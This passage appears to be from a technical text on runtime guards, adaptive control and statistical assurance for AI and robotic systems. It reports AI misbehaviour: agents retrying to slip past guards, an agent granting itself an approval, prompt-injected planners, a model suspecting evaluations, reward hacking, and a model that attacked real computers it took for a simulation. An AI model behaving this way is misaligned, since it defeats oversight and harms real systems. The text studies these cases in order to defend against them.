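On a laptop, the simulation used to check plans ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. If the time grows in proportion to the number of aircraft, checking a 60-second plan for fifteen of them would take about 16 seconds, but the controllers choose a new manoeuvre every two seconds. A late check takes control away from the planner but doesn't endanger the aircraft.

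The guarantee also depends on an accurate model. In the F-16 tests, the guard predicted the flights with the same simulation that produced them, so the tests can't show how well it handles model error. The fifteen aircraft cleared the guard's limit by only six inches, and a gust of wind could easily push them past it. The guard can allow for disturbances by computing every state they could lead to. For seven simple robots this took about 2 milliseconds, but Mehmood and colleagues considered it impractical for large nonlinear systems.

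### A guard in service on the F-16

In 2014, the US Air Force began equipping its F-16s with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system, a guard in which the pilot is the untrusted component. The system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take in a fixed recovery manoeuvre, rolling upright and pulling up hard, and compares that path with a digital terrain map. If it would soon be too late for the manoeuvre to work, the system takes control, carries out the manoeuvre and returns control to the pilot.

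By the early 2020s, the system's developers credited it with saving at least ten pilots, some of whom had lost consciousness. Its designers had ranked doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second, and avoiding collisions third. They therefore made it wait until almost the last moment to intervene, because pilots tend to switch off a system that interrupts them needlessly.

These rescues are stronger evidence than simulations that a guard can work, but they don't give a failure rate. Calculating one would require knowing how often the system acted needlessly and how often it failed to prevent a crash. The task suits a guard unusually well because the ground doesn't move, engineers have an accurate model of the aircraft, and a pilot almost never intends to hit the ground. Avoiding other aircraft, which move, requires a separate system.

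### Repeated attempts to pass a guard

A guard that checks proposals one at a time can become unreliable when the component is free to try again. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, consider a guard that wrongly admits 5% of unsafe proposals. If the component submits ten unsafe proposals and the guard's errors are independent, the probability that it admits at least one is

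1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

If a guard wrongly approves each unsafe proposal with 5% probability, and its errors are independent, the probability that it approves at least one of fifty is 92%. A component doesn't have to be malicious to make repeated attempts, since language-model agents routinely try something else after a refusal. If the errors aren't independent, the probability for ten unsafe proposals can be anywhere from 5%, when the guard approves either all of them or none, to 50%, when it never approves more than one.

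Wan and colleagues' remedy is to certify a whole set of actions at once. Call an action viable if it breaks no limit and leaves the fallback able to take over. Let A(x) be the set of viable actions in the true state x, and Â the set that the guard certifies. The component may choose freely from Â, and any other choice triggers the fallback. Their theorem states that

highest P(component carries out a non-viable proposal) = P(Â contains any non-viable action)

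where the highest probability is over all possible components, including one that has full information about the true state and the guard's errors. Retrying therefore can't raise the risk above the probability that the set itself is wrong.

Suppose the delivery robot's distance reading is 1.1 metres and its planner sets the speed directly. The guard uses this one reading to certify every speed up to 1 metre per second. All of those speeds are safe if the reading is no more than 0.5 metres too long. If the error is larger, some of them may be unsafe, but fifty requests for a higher speed don't make that more likely.

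Over T decisions, the probability of breaking a limit is at most

α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T + η

where each α is the risk that the certified set is wrong at one decision, and η is the risk that the engineers' original safety analysis fails. The sum can grow quickly. A robot that decides ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so to keep their total risk below 1% an hour, each α must average less than about one in 3.6 million. Wan and colleagues recommend a state estimate whose error bound holds for the whole run with a stated probability. The guard can then compute the certified set from this estimate by a fixed rule, which adds no further statistical risk.

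The guarantee also requires that the component can act only through the guard and can't cause the guard to relax its checks. A rule that skips the check whenever the planner reports high confidence would break the guarantee, because an unreliable planner could report high confidence every time.

### States that look alike

Certifying a set doesn't help when the guard can't tell which state the system is in. Consider the robot's ramp, which is safe when dry and dangerous when icy. Let β be the probability that the guard refuses the ramp when it is dry, and α the probability that it certifies an unsafe action when the ramp is icy. Let δ measure how well the guard's observations distinguish the two states, from 0 if they look exactly alike to 1 if they never look the same. Wan and colleagues prove that

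α + β + δ ≥ 1

The guard can respond only to what it observes, so its probability of admitting the ramp differs by at most δ between the two states. It admits the dry ramp with probability 1 − β, so it admits the icy one with probability at least 1 − β − δ. The probability of admitting the icy ramp can't exceed α.

If the dry and icy ramps look exactly alike to the sensor, a guard that admits the dry ramp 99% of the time also admits the icy one 99% of the time. With a sensor that gives δ = 0.6, a guard that admits the icy ramp only 1% of the time (α = 1%) must refuse the dry ramp at least 39% of the time. Raising δ to 0.98 would lower that minimum to 1%.

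The theorem leaves three ways to stay safe without telling the states apart. The operators can prevent the dangerous state, for instance by heating the ramp so ice can't form. The robot can choose an action that is safe in both states, such as the level route. If there is no such action, the fallback takes over.

The theorem also applies to the confusion between simulated and real networks in Anthropic's 2026 incidents. The more alike the two look to a guard, the less reliably it can allow attacks on simulated systems while blocking attacks on real ones. A fixed list of permitted network addresses avoids the problem because the guard doesn't need to determine whether a system is real.

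### Guardrails that steer towards recovery

Language model developers usually call guards "guardrails". Most guardrails classify a model's text and block what looks harmful, but blocking is a poor fallback when an agent is in the middle of a task. If the agent is steering a car towards an obstacle, blocking its commands may cause a crash.

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) presents ReGuard, a guardrail that replaces a dangerous action with a safer one. ReGuard is a small language model with about 1 billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning in simulators to estimate V, the smallest future margin, from a text description of the situation. The training gives it a way to judge proposed actions and a fallback policy that seeks the largest margin.

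In the first task, the agent steers a simulated vehicle between obstacles by choosing left, right or straight on at each step. The table shows the results when each guardrail's recovery policy controlled the vehicle for the whole run. A few runs neither reached the goal nor failed.

| Recovery policy | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with exact positions instead of text | 85.2% | 13.2% |
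| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on a language model's judgement of each action | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 22.8% | 76.8% |

ReGuard did much better than larger models not trained for the task. However, it recognised only 56% of the proposed actions that its own fallback failed to recover from. In Simplex terms, its estimate of the recoverable region is too large. ReGuard has no safety theorem, and an 18.8% failure rate would be unacceptable in a real car.

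Pandya and colleagues also used ReGuard to supervise three language models of different sizes, without retraining it for each. It raised their success rates more than any other guardrail tested, except one that had exact positions. A guardrail that stopped the simulation when it detected danger had the fewest failures, but it didn't help the models reach their goals. Adding a recovery policy to that guardrail made little difference, because it looked only one step ahead and usually intervened too late.

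The second task was to keep a shopping cart within a $50 budget by removing at most five items before checkout. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight carts, and so did GPT-4o without special training. Three smaller models succeeded with four or five. Eight carts are too few to establish more than a rough difference.

In the third task, the ReGuard guardrail gave spoken-style advice to a driver simulated by another language model. When ReGuard stepped in only at dangerous moments, the share of successful trips rose from 44.9% to 64.2%. With a driver that listened only to urgent-sounding advice, it rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. The researchers gave ReGuard the correct steering action in its prompt, so this task tested how well it could persuade the driver, not whether it knew what to do.

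An agent can also recover on its own if the guard explains why it refused an action. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a simulated planner for medical evacuations, which must follow rules about where patient records may go and who must approve a transfer. The shield tries each proposed action on a copy of the simulated world and carries it out only if the result complies with the rules.

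The shield was tested on 400 missions with a scripted planner that had no access to the rules. Without the shield, every mission delivered the record, but 77.0% broke a rule. With the shield, none broke a rule and 85.0% delivered the record. The shield blocked at least one action in 308 missions, and in 80.5% of those the planner used the explanation to find a permitted alternative. The planner abandoned the other 60 because it couldn't reach a suitable facility without breaking a rule.

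The shield needs to remember past actions, because a series of individually harmless actions can break a rule. In a test with nine attacks and nine harmless sequences, a guard that checked each action separately let six attacks succeed and refused three harmless sequences. The full shield stopped all nine attacks and refused none of the harmless sequences. Kekatos and colleagues designed both the attacks and the rules, so the result probably overstates how well the shield works.

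### When the guard's own model is wrong

The delivery robot's 2.7-metre rule depends on the robot being able to brake at 1 metre per second squared. If wet leaves halve that deceleration, the robot may still be moving at 1.4 metres per second when it reaches the person, even though the guard has worked as designed.

*RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) adds a monitor that estimates how far the system is departing from its model. The guard switches to a robust fallback when this estimate is too high or when the system nears the edge of the recoverable region. For the robot, such a monitor could compare actual braking with commanded braking. It would have to detect the leaves before the robot needed to stop.

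If a guard relies on the same camera network as the planner, errors in that network affect both. Giving the guard a separate sensor, such as a laser rangefinder, reduces this risk.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose a Simplex layer for machines that use large pretrained models. They want each learned component to report "unknown" when its assumptions fail, so that the rest of the system doesn't treat a guess as a fact. This helps only if the component can detect when its assumptions have failed.

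### The cost of caution

Designers can protect a guard against model error by making worst-case assumptions. Suppose they allow for braking at half strength and for a person who walks towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second. The robot then needs 4 seconds to stop, and the required distance reading rises from 2.7 to almost 11 metres. The robot would hardly ever reach full speed on a busy pavement.

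Mehmood and colleagues note that a guard can be perfectly safe by rejecting every new plan, so a safety figure means little without a measure of how much useful work the system still does. Kekatos and colleagues also tested their shield with a small language model as the planner. With malicious instructions inserted, the model reached a forbidden state in 6 of 12 missions without the shield and in none of 12 with it. But the shield refused an average of 4.6 actions per ordinary mission, compared with 2.4 per mission with malicious instructions, so it interfered more with missions that were unlikely to break a rule.

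Some excess caution comes from mistakes. An early version of the shield looked up the same approval under two different names, so it refused all 33 legitimate sequences of one kind. The hand-written tests missed this, and the researchers found it only by generating random test cases.

### Routes that avoid the guard

A guard can block only the actions that pass through it. The delivery robot has few ways around a guard, because every command goes to the same motors and brakes. A software agent may have several tools that can produce the same effect. Kekatos and colleagues found that three of their agent's tools could put a patient record in a forbidden place without triggering the relevant check, and that the agent could issue itself an approval it was supposed to get from someone else.

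They fixed both faults by checking every tool that can place a record and by recording who gave each approval. But they had found the three unchecked tools largely by accident, and they don't claim to have found every gap. Even a machine-written proof that the guard's program is correct wouldn't cover a tool that the program never checks.

Developers can reduce the number of routes by giving the agent fewer tools, or by placing the check where the effect occurs, for example in the database that holds the records. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) gives individual components their own switching rules, which engineers derive from contracts. With several guards, engineers also have to check that the contracts are compatible. Wan and colleagues' theorem covers only a single guard through which every action passes.

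### Harms that no rule mentions

ReGuard's shopping test counted any cart under $50 as a success, because its margin ℓ was the budget minus the total price. An agent could therefore pass by removing a customer's medicine and keeping the biscuits. A better estimate of V wouldn't prevent this, since ℓ doesn't measure that harm.

*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) tests language models that advise the operators of industrial plants. It checks each recommended action against a written profile of the plant, which covers the evidence required, the operating procedures, who may authorise what, and the physical consequences to avoid. A model can diagnose a fault correctly and still fail by recommending an action outside its authority. "Hold", "verify" and "escalate" count as valid actions when the evidence is poor.

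Misra and colleagues state that a pass applies only to one action under one version of a profile, and doesn't show that the model, the profile or the plant is safe. Engineers have to write and review each profile, and the first release covers only a chemical reactor and a distillation column. Writing a profile for a general-purpose agent would be much harder, as shown by the police tip case, where a rule about forms was missing.

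## Learning about a component by testing it and using it

The delivery robot's guard relies on an assumed braking strength, but wet leaves can halve the actual strength. The robot's makers could design for the worst braking they can imagine, but the robot would then move very slowly. They could also have the robot estimate how it brakes and steers as it drives, and run trials before releasing it. Both methods replace an assumption with evidence, but that evidence can be weaker than it looks.

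### Estimating while correcting

An adaptive controller estimates the unknown part of a system from its responses, adjusts its corrections to fit the estimate, and repeats this while the system runs. In the earlier steering rule, the unknown part is b, the ratio of actual to commanded movement. Suppose the robot is 10 centimetres right of the middle, the controller commands a move of 10 centimetres to the left, and the robot ends up 12 centimetres left of the middle. It has moved 22 centimetres, so b is 2.2. The controller changes k from 1 to 1/2.2, and the next correction brings the robot back to the middle instead of swinging it out further.

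On a real pavement, bumps also move the robot. If uₜ is the command at step t and each bump shifts the robot by a random amount with standard deviation σ, the usual estimate of b and its standard error are:

b̂ = Σ uₜ(xₜ − xₜ₊₁) / Σ uₜ²

standard error = σ / √(Σ uₜ²)

The error shrinks only if the commands are large or numerous. With σ = 0.5 centimetres, a single 10-centimetre command gives b to within about 0.05. But once the robot stays near the middle, its commands are only about half a centimetre, and a single command gives an error of about 1, which is too large to be useful. Even 100 such commands leave an error of about 0.1. Good control therefore gives the estimator little information. If the estimator also discounts old measurements so that it can follow changes such as new tyres, its estimate can drift while the robot stays near the middle, until the robot starts to swing. The swings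 then supply enough information to correct the estimate, a pattern engineers call bursting.

With two unknowns, even endless data may not be enough. Suppose that without correction the deviation would be multiplied by a at each step:

x(next) = a·x − b·u

One robot has a = 1 and b = 1. Another has a = 2 and b = 3, so its deviation doubles at each step if nobody corrects it, but it responds three times as strongly to correction. With the rule u = 0.5x, both robots halve their deviation at each step, so nobody can tell them apart from recordings. If the controller then raises k from 0.5 to 1, the first robot returns to the middle in one step and the second swings from side to side forever.

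To separate the unknowns, the inputs have to keep varying in enough different ways, a condition called persistent excitation. For this example, it requires a window length N and a constant α > 0 such that over every N consecutive steps

Σ (p·xₜ + q·uₜ)² ≥ α for all p and q with p² + q² = 1

The rule u = 0.5x fails the condition because every term is zero when q = −2p. A controller can meet the condition by adding small deliberate wiggles to its commands. With wiggles of 2 centimetres, the error in b falls to about 0.025 after 100 steps.

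Probing is risky because nobody knows the response in advance. If b is really 4.2, a 2-centimetre wiggle moves the robot more than 8 centimetres. A guard could restrict probes to actions from which the fallback can recover, but it would need a limit on b before the robot has measured b. The most useful measurements can also be the most dangerous, such as how far the robot slides when it brakes at full speed on ice.

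### Instability from small unmodelled dynamics

In the late 1970s, several research teams proved that their adaptive controllers were stable. The proofs assumed that designers knew certain facts about the plant's structure exactly, including how quickly its response fades at high frequencies. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) examined what happens when those assumptions are slightly wrong and a disturbance is present.

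In their main simulation, the designer believes that the plant is 2/(s + 1), which takes about a second to respond. The real plant contains one more part:

2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

The extra part delays slow signals by only about 0.13 seconds. The controller computes its command from the target and the measured output, each multiplied by its own adjustable setting. It compares the measured output with an ideal system's output and changes each setting at a rate proportional to the difference times the signal that setting multiplies.

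| Target | Disturbance added to the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | None | No instability observed |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8t | Output seems to settle, then becomes unstable |
| 0 | 3.0 | Output seems to settle, then becomes unstable |

At a frequency of 16.1, this plant, with its starting settings, returns a wave upside down, and the adaptive loop reinforces the wave until it grows without limit. A designer can avoid targets that contain this frequency but can't keep it out of the disturbances.

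The last two rows are more troubling because the output looks steady while the loop drifts toward instability. A disturbance appears in both the measured output and the error, and the adjustment rule multiplies the two. The product includes the square of the disturbance, which is never negative, so on average the disturbance keeps pushing the feedback setting in the same direction. With fixed settings, this loop would stay stable up to about 26 times the starting feedback strength, but the adaptive rule gradually moves the feedback toward that limit. Rohrs and colleagues found that a smaller disturbance only delays the failure, and that the delay grows with the inverse square of the disturbance's size. A disturbance one tenth as large takes about 100 times as long to cause failure, so a test could easily end too early to reveal the problem.

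The small-gain theorem doesn't help here because the adjustment mechanism has infinite gain. Rohrs and colleagues proved this by showing that a steady wave of error can produce an output wave that grows in proportion to time. Their account of how this leads to instability was partly heuristic, and they checked it by simulation. They concluded that engineers could not use the existing adaptive algorithms with confidence. The paper prompted so much discussion and research that its 1985 journal version appeared with a commentary by Karl Åström.

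### Repairs and their conditions

Some obvious repairs fail. Filtering the error signal, for example, only moves the destabilising input to a lower frequency, according to Rohrs and colleagues. Repairs that do work usually restrict the adaptation:

- With a dead zone, the controller stops adjusting when the error is small enough for a disturbance to explain it. The designer has to know how large disturbances can be.
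- With leakage, the settings constantly drift back towards default values. This needs no limit on the disturbance, but it keeps the settings slightly wrong even when there is none.
- With projection, the settings can't leave a chosen range. The designer has to know a range that includes good settings and excludes dangerous ones.

In the simulated example, capping the feedback at ten times its starting strength would stop the slow drift well short of 26. The cap alone would not rule out the first kind of instability, which began while the settings were still well inside the stable range. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues proved in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* that a smooth form of projection makes an adaptive controller robust to unmodelled dynamics. Their proof covers linear plants that do not change over time and whose entire state the sensors can measure.

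Another approach is to prepare several models in advance, each with its own controller, and switch to the controller whose model best matches the plant's recent responses. The system then uses only controller settings that have already been analysed. This works only if one of the prepared models is close enough to the plant, and each additional unknown multiplies the number of models needed.

All these repairs require some of the prior knowledge that adaptation was supposed to replace, but much less of it. For example, a designer may know that b lies between 0.5 and 5 long before anyone knows its value.

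### The X-15 crash

The X-15 was a rocket plane that the US Air Force and NASA flew to the edge of space between 1959 and 1968. One of the three aircraft, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller called the MH-96. On 15 November 1967 the X-15-3 broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call this accident the only one in aerospace to have killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

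An aeroplane's control surfaces have little effect in thin air and a strong effect lower down. In the steering rule, this means b changes greatly during a flight, so no single k suits all of it. The MH-96 didn't estimate b. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky explain in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* that it increased its gains until it detected the first signs of oscillation and then reduced them. This is a form of probing, in which the controller finds the limit of stability by staying close to it. Pilots generally rated the X-15-3 at least as highly as the other two aircraft, especially during re-entry, when flight conditions changed fastest.

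Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, give a second-by-second account of the crash. One minute after launch, the motor of a wingtip experiment began to arc, disturbing the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Adams reported warning lights and the loss of his pitch and roll dampers. The aircraft slowly turned away from its direction of flight and, almost four minutes after launch, entered a spin. It came out of the spin about half a minute later in an upside-down dive. Seven seconds after that, the MH-96 began to drive the control surfaces back and forth to their limits at their maximum speed, 26 degrees per second. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds later.

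Engineers already knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate in this way when its gains were near their maximum. Barshi and colleagues attribute the aircraft's destruction to the loads from these oscillations, and think Adams would probably have prevented the oscillations by disengaging the MH-96 when he switched to manual control. But the MH-96 was only the last part of a longer failure. Managers had not required environmental tests of the experiment that arced, and ground controllers kept telling Adams he was in good shape despite clear signs of malfunction. Barshi and colleagues think the flight could very likely have been recovered if ground control had aborted the mission when those signs appeared.

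Dydek and colleagues simulated the aircraft and a reconstruction of the MH-96. They represented the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in one of the combined pitch and roll surfaces. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb and went into a spinning dive, much as the real one did. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking manoeuvre or the recovery from the spin. They conclude that the controller's adjustable gains could not compensate because the change made the aircraft too different from the model on which the controller was based.

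They then replaced the MH-96 with a modern design. Its main controller has fixed settings for each of several flight conditions, and an adaptive part tries only to restore that controller's behaviour after something changes. The design also accounts for the limits on the control surfaces. When a surface reaches its limit, the aircraft no longer responds to larger commands, and a simple adaptive rule would adjust as if the aircraft itself had changed. The new design calculates how much of the error comes from the limit and adapts only to the rest.

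In the simulation, the new controller recovered from the same failure and completed the manoeuvre. Dydek and colleagues infer that with modern controllers all 200 or so X-15 flights would have ended safely. That goes well beyond their evidence. They chose the 80% loss as a sufficient explanation, working from the radio transcript, and nobody has shown that it occurred. The new controller's mathematics also assumes this kind of fault, a loss of control effectiveness with known limits on the surfaces. The simulation left out the pilot's misleading instruments and the decisions on the ground.

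### What a run of successes shows

Makers who don't want a system to learn while it is in use can test it first and then leave it unchanged. If a component fails with probability p on each trial, it passes n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, that is about 5%. So if the delivery robot completes 3,000 trial deliveries without a failure, its makers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.1%.

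Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*, give the general formula. With k failures in n trials, the upper limit ε at confidence 1 − δ is the solution of

Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j)·εʲ·(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j trials out of n. One failure in 3,000 raises the limit to about 0.16%, and two raise it to 0.21%.

Using the formula requires no knowledge of how the component works, which makes it attractive for opaque networks. But the trials must be independent draws from the conditions of use. Suppose the makers complete 30 deliveries on each of 100 streets, and whether the robot fails depends entirely on the street. Then they have only 100 independent trials, and the limit is 3%.

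The makers must also not train the component on the test data or choose it by its test result. Suppose they try 20 versions, each with a true failure rate of 0.1%, and test each on 3,000 new deliveries. There is a 64% chance that at least one version passes without a failure, even though none is better than the others. Holding data back for testing leaves fewer examples for training. Pick-to-Learn needs no separate test set. It trains on a small subset, adds the example on which the design does worst, and repeats until the design works on all the remaining examples. The fewer examples the final design needed, the stronger the guarantee.

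### From single steps to whole runs

A test of complete deliveries covers whole runs, but only as often as the trials happened to sample each starting point. A barrier certificate covers every starting point in a set. It is a function B of the state, never negative, that works rather like a measure of danger:

- B(x) is at most η in every permitted starting state.
- B(x) is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
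- From any state, the average value of B rises by at most c in one step.

The probability of reaching an unsafe state within T steps is then at most

η + c·T

To see why, suppose that each run stops as soon as it becomes unsafe. The average of B is at most η at the start and at most η + cT after T steps. Since B is at least 1 in every run that has become unsafe, the share of such runs can't exceed that average.

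Engineers who know the plant can calculate such a function from its equations. *LUCID* (Casablanca, Schön and colleagues, 2025) constructs one from recorded pairs, each made up of a state and the state that followed it. Its software uses these pairs to estimate how the average of any smooth function changes in one step, then searches for a B built from a limited number of waves. Restricting B in this way makes the search a standard linear optimisation problem.

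Their introductory example is the steering rule with b = 1 and k = 0.5 in different units, plus a random bump at each step. With η of about 0.006 and c of about 0.004, the certificate guarantees a safety probability of at least 93.07% over 15 steps. A direct calculation shows that the real risk is less than one in a billion, so the certificate is valid but very loose. Its upper limit on the risk also rises with every step, so it guarantees nothing after 250 steps, which take 25 seconds for a controller that acts ten times a second.

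| System | State variables | Steps | Certified safety | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory example | 1 | 15 | 93.1% | 1 second |
| First nonlinear benchmark | 2 | 5 | 63.2% | 4.6 minutes |
| Second nonlinear benchmark | 2 | 5 | 51.6% | 3.3 minutes |
| Overtaking car steered by a neural network | 3 | 5 | 53.7% | 94 minutes |

Simulations from selected starting points put the true figures at about 95% to 100%. The method assumes that the recorded steps are independent, that they start from states spread evenly over the whole range, and that sensors measure the entire state. A simulator can meet these conditions, but a robot on a street can't easily do so. Each of the two nonlinear benchmarks used 1,000 recorded steps. Casablanca and colleagues say that their benchmark certificates hold only for the behaviour estimated from the data. Their theory allows for a safety margin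 to cover the difference between the estimated behaviour and the real system, which would lower the certified percentages further.

Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, certify safety for only one step. They argue that guarantees over many steps are generally out of reach without prior knowledge, such as a limit on how sharply the system's response can change between neighbouring states. Samples alone can't rule out a small patch of ice between two tested spots. Casablanca and colleagues fill such gaps by assuming smoothness, whereas Wu and colleagues avoid that assumption by letting the guarantee fail in a small share of states.

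Their guarantee concerns the next step only. With confidence 1 − δ, at least a share 1 − α₁ of the states in the safe set are ones from which the system stays safe at the next step with probability at least 1 − α₂. Their basic method needs this many recorded steps:

N ≥ 2/(α₁α₂) × (ln(1/δ) + m + 1)

Here m is the number of adjustable coefficients in the certificate. With α₁ and α₂ at 5% and δ at one in a million, a system with two state variables needs 15,053 recorded steps, and a system with seven needs 114,253. The calculation takes less than three seconds. The method found a certificate in five of nine examples. In at least one of the others, no certificate of this kind exists because some disturbances push the system out of the safe set. A second kind of certificate, which gives a separate safety probability for each state, covers such cases.

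Wu and colleagues point out that N doesn't depend directly on the number of state variables. In their examples, however, m doubles with each added variable, so the same kind of certificate for 20 variables would need about 840 million recorded steps. Running several trials from each state strengthens the guarantee. With 1,000 states and one trial from each, they could guarantee 80% safety at the next step for 80% of states. Ten trials from each state raised the guaranteed safety to 96%, but repeating trials requires a simulator or some way to reset the system.

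Repeating a one-step guarantee doesn't give a strong guarantee for a whole run. At 95% per step, the chance of staying safe for ten steps may be only 60%. The system may also often visit the 5% of states that the guarantee doesn't cover. If those states lie along the kerb and the pavement slopes towards it, the robot could spend much of its time there. Wu and colleagues say their method doesn't guarantee the safety of every trajectory, and they propose reapplying it at each step as a form of monitoring.

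### When the tests no longer apply

All these guarantees assume that the component in use is the one the makers tested, and that it meets the same conditions. Distribution shift breaks the second assumption. Suppose the robot fails on 10% of deliveries in heavy rain and never otherwise. If it rained heavily during 1% of the trials, the overall failure rate was 0.1%. In a city where it rains heavily during 20% of deliveries, the rate is 2%. If it never rained heavily during the trials, they give no limit on the failure rate in heavy rain. People may also hardly notice the relevant change. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a vision system trained on summer images that behaves differently when the leaves change colour.

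When a component is replaced, the count of trials restarts at zero unless the makers can show that the change doesn't matter. Completing 3,000 trial deliveries takes a month at 100 a day. If the vendor of the robot's language model updates it every two weeks, each version completes at most 1,400 deliveries, and the best limit the makers can reach is about 0.2%. An adaptive controller changes its settings continuously, so the makers may have tested settings that it no longer uses.

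A language model can also respond to signs that it is being tested. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In the Institute's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended.

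That figure does not show that the model's suspicion changed its behavior, and considering a possibility is weaker than believing it. The figure also doesn't show that the model can tell tests from real work, because that depends on how often it has the same suspicion during real tasks. If that rate were also 96%, the suspicion would not help it distinguish the two, and the tests would resemble real use in this respect. If the rate were 1%, the tests would mostly measure the model in a state that seldom occurs in use.

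In the second case, testers lose much of their evidence. Suppose a model completes 3,000 test runs without a failure but is suspicious in 96% of them. Testers then have only 120 runs from which to judge how it behaves when it suspects nothing. From these they can conclude that its failure rate in that state is below about 2.5%, whereas all 3,000 runs would have supported a limit of 0.1%. They must also be able to identify the 120 runs, which is difficult if the model doesn't always write down its suspicions. More tests of the same kind would add few unsuspecting runs, so testers need more realistic tests or records of real work. Suspicion can also cause harm in real use, as when Claude Mythos 5 attacked real computers that it took for part of a simulation.

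### What certifiers ask for

Traditional safety standards assume that engineers can trace each requirement to the code that meets it, which they can't do for a trained network. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, sorts AI technologies into three classes. Engineers can assess the first under existing safety standards. For the second they need additional methods to show that the technology has the necessary properties, and for the third no known set of methods is enough. The report also distinguishes components that take part in a safety function from those that engineers have isolated so that they can't affect it. It offers guidance, but its planned successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, is to set requirements.

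The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning in 2024 that closely follows the logic of sampling. Applicants must define the conditions in which the component will operate, show that their data represent those conditions, keep test data separate from training data, and give limits on how much worse the component may perform on new inputs. The system must also monitor whether it is still within those conditions. The guidance covers models that developers freeze before approval and excludes those that keep learning in service, such as an adaptive network that might help a damaged aircraft.

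Grosvenor and colleagues compare guidance from EASA, the US Federal Aviation Administration, nuclear regulators and other bodies. They find five common requirements: a validated reference that makes the final decision, an independent check on every important action, explicit handling of unfamiliar inputs, a person who can override the system, and a documented life cycle. A component's confidence in its own output can't satisfy the first two, because that confidence may be high even when the output is wrong, in conditions new to the component. They work for a company whose product follows this pattern, and they acknowledge that their sources range from draft standards to research papers and don't form a single set of rules. Still, the first two requirements match the Simplex design.

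A maker of delivery robots could meet most of these demands for a camera network by listing the streets, weather and speeds its robots will encounter and testing the network in each. The first step in EASA's process is a problem for a general-purpose agent, because nobody can list the conditions in which people will use it.

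## Reading and steering the inside of a neural network

Testers who treat the delivery robot's language model as a closed box can learn only from what goes in and what comes out. Its makers can also record the numbers inside the network while it works and change them before it produces its answer. In control terms, recording gives them extra sensors and changing gives them extra actuators.

### Probes and steering vectors

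A language model handles text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer it represents every token by a list of numbers, its activations, which is often several thousand entries long. Call one such list h. A probe estimates a property from h, for example whether the customer who wrote the message is angry. Most probes are linear:

reading = w·h + b

Here w contains one weight for each entry of h, w·h is the sum of the products of matching entries, and b is a constant. Researchers fit w and b by regression, using activations recorded for texts whose property they already know.

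A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to h while the model runs. A simple way to make one is to average the activations over many angry texts and subtract the average over many calm texts. Adding this vector should make the later layers respond as if the text were angrier, and subtracting it should do the opposite.

Probes need little computation, because the model has to compute h anyway. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and probes that detect it in real time. A probe's usefulness depends on how often the model cheats. If a probe flags 90% of runs with cheating and 1% of honest runs, then 99% of its alarms are correct for a model that cheats in half of its runs. For a model that cheats in 0.8% of runs, the rate that Gray Swan measured for GPT-6.2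 Astra, only 42% are correct, so anyone who checks the alarms will mostly be reviewing honest runs.

### Observability and controllability

In the mathematical sense used by control engineers, a system is observable if its sensor readings over some finite period, together with the commands it received, are enough to determine its initial state. It is controllable if commands to its actuators can take it from any state to any other.

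Suppose the robot moves along a straight pavement with position p and speed v, and each command u changes the speed:

p(next) = p + v

v(next) = v + u

If a sensor measures a robot's position, two readings also give its speed, so the system is observable. If the sensor measures only speed, the position can never be determined, because a robot ten metres further along would produce the same readings. The system is controllable if the motor is strong enough, because two commands can then bring the robot to any position and speed. If the robot has a thermometer but no cooler, the temperature of the ice cream in its cargo box is observable but not controllable.

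Rudolf Kalman reduced both questions to a calculation for linear systems with n state variables, where x(next) = Ax + Bu and y = Cx. The system is controllable exactly when the matrix [B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank n, and observable exactly when the matrix formed by stacking C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ vertically has rank n. A language model isn't linear, and n would be 4 million for one layer with 1,000 tokens of 4,000 numbers each. Nosrati and colleagues see more scope for this kind of analysis in state-space models, a family of language models whose layers carry information forward through equations similar to those above.

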